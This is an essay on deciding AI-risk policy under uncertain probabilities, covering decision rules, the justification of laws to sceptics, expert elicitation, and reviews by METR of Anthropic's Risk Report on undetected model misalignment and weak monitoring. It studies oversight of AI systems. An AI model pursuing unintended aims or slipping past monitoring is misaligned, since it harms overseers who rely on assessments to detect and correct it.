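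### When no single number is credible

Stefánsson doubts that it is prudent to base decisions on experts' exact probabilities of extinction through AI, because the experts would readily accept that they are guessing. For dangers that people understand somewhat better, he suggests using a range. Someone who is confident only that the probability of a climate catastrophe lies between 10% and 20% can use a rule called maxmin expected utility. They work out the lowest expected utility each option could have for any probability in that range, then choose the option whose lowest value is highest.

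With a range of 0.38% to 3%, the expected loss is up to $3 trillion if the government does nothing and up to $2.8 trillion if it buys the $100 billion precaution, including the cost. Under the rule, the government should therefore buy it. Whenever a precaution only lowers a risk, the rule amounts to using the highest probability in the range. This gives a lot of power to whoever decides which experts to include. If the range ran up to 12%, the rule would justify spending $1 trillion.

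A less cautious version takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected results. The $100 billion precaution is then worth its cost if the worst result gets a weight of more than 24%, the same figure as before. A range reflects how little people know better than a single number does, but someone still has to decide how pessimistic to be.

If people know only that a catastrophe is possible, they could ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is little help with extinction, which could happen whether or not the government buys a precaution.

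It is often more useful to look for options that do well at every probability in the range. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk from AI were negligible. If a precaution brings other benefits worth B, whatever the risk of catastrophe, its threshold falls to

(K − B) / (rL).

Suppose the $100 billion programme protects power grids and hospitals from cyberattacks and prevents $90 billion of ordinary crime. The net cost is then $10 billion and the threshold is 0.1%, so the typical superforecaster and the typical AI expert can both support it. Another commenter on the essay added that a policy should also work well if the risk is high. This matters because a government that adopts only what everyone can accept may choose cheap, useful measures that leave most of a large danger in place.

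Stefánsson also discusses postponing the decision, or choosing an option that is easy to adjust when better evidence arrives. A government unsure whether to license AI developers could start by training inspectors and requiring companies to report accidents, which would let it introduce licences quickly later. Either approach works only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe, so waiting is riskier when the danger might come without smaller failures first.

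Some decisions require only a ranking of the options. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It notes that two models can give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard above another. If a ministry has a fixed budget, that ranking may be all it needs. But the ministry can't use the ranking to decide whether the budget should be $10 billion or $100 billion, and two models can also produce the same ranking because their builders made the same mistaken assumption.

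Experts can report the strength of their evidence as well as a probability, as Aven recommends. Rae and Alexander cite work by Aven, Roger Flage and others that would centre a risk assessment on an explanation of the uncertainty instead of the usual probability. According to Beard and colleagues, the United Nations climate panel's reports use terms such as "likely" for the probability of a finding and separate terms for the scientists' confidence in it, based on the quality of the evidence and how far specialists agree. A report on AI might give a probability of "1%, with low confidence, because specialists dispute how loss of control would happen".

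The low confidence gives a government more reason to pay for research and to avoid commitments that are hard to undo, but it doesn't change the threshold. Rae and Alexander caution that nobody has settled how best to communicate the strength of evidence, or whether experts can separate that strength from the estimate.

### Justifying a costly policy to people who doubt the number

Besides objecting that these estimates are imprecise, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes the public an explanation when it restricts what people may do, and that a probability of extinction from AI can't serve as one. Someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't have to give reasons, because nobody has to bet. But a law that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download burdens particular people, who are entitled to ask where the number came from. They say that in a liberal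 democracy the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

One way to defend a probability to a sceptic is to point to a reference class, as an insurer does with past accidents among similar drivers. For extinction through AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Another way is to use a theory. Astronomers combine one with thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament speculated, for example, that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident, or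 that it might leave people alone and look for resources in space. A third way is to rely on the forecaster's personal judgement. A sceptic could accept that from someone with a good track record, but nobody has a track record on questions like this one.

The essay's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using such forecasts privately, or to governments using forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs. They also accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree.

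Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who give up numbers will still describe the risk in words like "negligible" or "serious", which listeners will take to mean very different things. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that numbers don't prevent this. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times the figure they would call optimistic. They say officials turn experts' vague fears into precise numbers and then back into vague fears. Khan's remark does show that people can interpret the same percentage very differently, but her listeners could see how unusual her idea of optimism was because she gave a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a number, around 0.015%, to say how far off she was.

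Another argument for numbers is that they show how opinions change. In mid-December 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022 this had risen to 70%, and the invasion began 13 days later. Anyone following the forecast had a clearer warning than they would have got from newspapers that disagreed. This example supports using numbers for unusual political events, but it does little to support using them for extinction, because wars have happened many times, forecasters could watch the troops gather, and the answer came within weeks.

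Giving probabilities also limits how far people can consistently change their estimates after new evidence. Suppose one adviser gives extinction a 0.1% chance and gives a 2% chance that an AI-assisted attack blacks out a large country within five years. If the blackout happens, the adviser can't consistently raise the extinction estimate above 5%, because even if every path to extinction ran through such a blackout, 0.1% is only a twentieth of 2%. A second adviser, who gives extinction 5% and the blackout 50%, can go no higher than 10%. Even if neither adviser's starting figures are accurate, it is useful for a government to know in advance how much a blackout could change their advice. It couldn't work this out from words such as "unlikely".

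The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that doing nothing also relies on a probability. A government that rejects the $100 billion precaution as not worth the money is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1%, and it has no better reference class or theory for that belief than its critics have for 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the danger also relies on a probability with no better basis.

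This reply works against officials who say they are avoiding speculation by doing nothing, but it doesn't show that every refusal to act depends on believing the probability is low. A government may believe the probability is 3% and still reject the precaution because it doubts the precaution would work, or because the burden would fall unfairly on a few people. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that only those who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case.

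Who bears that burden depends on what the default is. The owner of a new nuclear plant has to show that it is safe before it starts up, because an accident would harm people who never agreed to the risk. If AI is like a nuclear plant, its developers need to justify going ahead, but if it is more like publishing a book, the government needs to justify stopping them. The probability of catastrophe is relevant to which comparison fits better, but neither side can settle the question with it.

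Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a panel's 3% estimate alone can't justify a law to people who don't trust the panel. But a government can often argue that the risk exceeds a threshold, without defending an exact figure. For the $10 billion precaution, it only has to persuade the public that the risk is above 0.1%. People with very different beliefs can accept that, so long as the government also explains how the catastrophe might happen and how the precaution would help. If the loss is $100 trillion, a government proposing a trillion-dollar precaution has to persuade the public that the risk is at least 10%, which takes much stronger evidence than a survey.

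### Describing more or measuring better

Rae and Alexander want experts to describe risks more and quantify them less. They found no evidence that elaborate ways of processing expert opinions make accident forecasts more accurate. One review found more than 30 papers on shipping accidents alone that combined expert opinions in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that use probabilities to link possible causes to their effects. Most claimed to make the results more objective or less biased, but none showed that the results were more accurate. Averaging the experts' answers gives most of the benefit with much less effort.

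Rae and Alexander also think that elaborate methods can do harm, because a sophisticated calculation makes people more confident even if it is no more accurate. Managers who have an impressive risk figure may stop looking for the problems it missed. Rae and Alexander would prefer an open discussion of where the danger comes from, what protects people now and how good the evidence is, since better equipment and organisation are what make a plant safer.

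Beard and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from a review of 67 published claims about existential risks. Almost half of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. They don't expect people to stop producing such numbers, and they think society needs them to set priorities and to weigh dangers against each other, for example when a technology could prevent one catastrophe but cause another. They propose replacing individual guesses and simple surveys with structured methods such as Delphi and IDEA.

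David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events can be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease couldn't be, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave useful answers that broadly agreed. One still thought it impossible, but now argued that public health measures would always stop such a disease in time.

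This exercise produced the kind of description that Rae and Alexander want. A health ministry could examine the holdout's reason by checking whether its own measures would cope with a disease of the kind the others described. But the exercise did not show that the specialists' probabilities were accurate. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that structured methods improve accuracy on other subjects, including studies in which Cooke's performance weights beat simple averages and a finding that one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved people's forecasts. Those studies used questions with checkable answers, though, and Beard and colleagues accept that nobody can test experts' skill at predicting unprecedented catastrophes in this way. They rate methods such as Delphi and IDEA above simple surveys for rigour and for handling uncertainty, but those ratings are themselves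 expert judgements. A structured method can also leave the probability very uncertain, as in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, where the answers were compatible with anything from about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe to near certainty.

Rae and Alexander are more convincing than Beard and colleagues about how accurate estimates of catastrophe are, but less convincing about what decisions require. An engineer can make a laboratory safer without estimating a probability, but a treasury dividing money between laboratories and AI needs some idea of which danger is more likely, even if it is accurate only to within a factor of ten. Structured elicitation is worth doing when it produces reasons that someone can check and when a tenfold change in the answer would change the decision. If neither is true, an average of a few quick estimates is enough.

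Jackson and colleagues want to develop quantitative models of the risks from AI, but they acknowledge that nobody can test such a model against past catastrophes, the way an insurer can test a flood model against flood records, and that near misses are poorly documented. The workshop participants suggested testing parts of a model instead, for instance by measuring by experiment how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They also suggested varying each assumption to see which ones affect the result. If doubling the number of attackers barely changes the result, a rough estimate of that number is enough.

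The participants also warned that many current models give only a lower bound on the probability, because they cover only a few of a very large number of scenarios. Suppose a model of nine kinds of attack gives a total probability of 0.2%. If that is a sound lower bound, it justifies the precaution with a threshold of 0.1%. But it can't justify rejecting the one with a threshold of 1%, since the missing scenarios might raise the total above 1%. A regulator who wants to declare a system safe needs an upper bound, which is much harder to get.

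### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its grounds

A risk assessment in words can be as hard to use as a bare percentage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's AI models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It calls severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments, two of which conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

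How strongly four such arguments together support "very unlikely" depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose each argument starts from even odds, and two conclude that a catastrophe is "unlikely" (15%) and two that it is "somewhat unlikely" (30%). If the arguments rest on separate evidence, together they reduce the probability to about 0.6%. If they all rest on the same observations, the probability may be no lower than 15%.

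Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

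A reassuring answer is weak evidence if the method would probably have given it even when the danger was high. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that an assessment calls 95% of safe models safe but also 80% of dangerous ones. A "safe" result lowers the chance of danger only to about 4.2%. If the assessment called only 10% of dangerous models safe, the same result would lower it to about 0.6%.

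The grounds for a judgement also determine how long it stays valid. A risk that is low because safeguards work may stay low when the company builds a more capable model, if the safeguards still work on it. A risk that is low because the models can't do much harm may rise with the next release. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the three reviewers, has also warned of a 50% risk to humanity by 2030. His two views are consistent, because the review is about the models of July 2026 and the warning is about what companies may build over the following years. For the same reason, a government would be wrong to quote the review as evidence that AI in general is safe.

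Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

METR's work on a related danger, that AI might automate research and development, shows why a low risk may still call for action. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from this source was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt precautions while the risk is still low, so a low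 risk is no reason to ignore it.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. But the redactions leave a legislator who has to defend a costly law, or a decision not to pass one, with little to show the public except METR's word. Jackson and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, in which trusted technical bodies see the details and the public sees the main findings. A law requiring companies to show the full evidence to such a body would be a small burden compared with restricting AI development, so it would be worth passing even if the probability of catastrophe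 were low.
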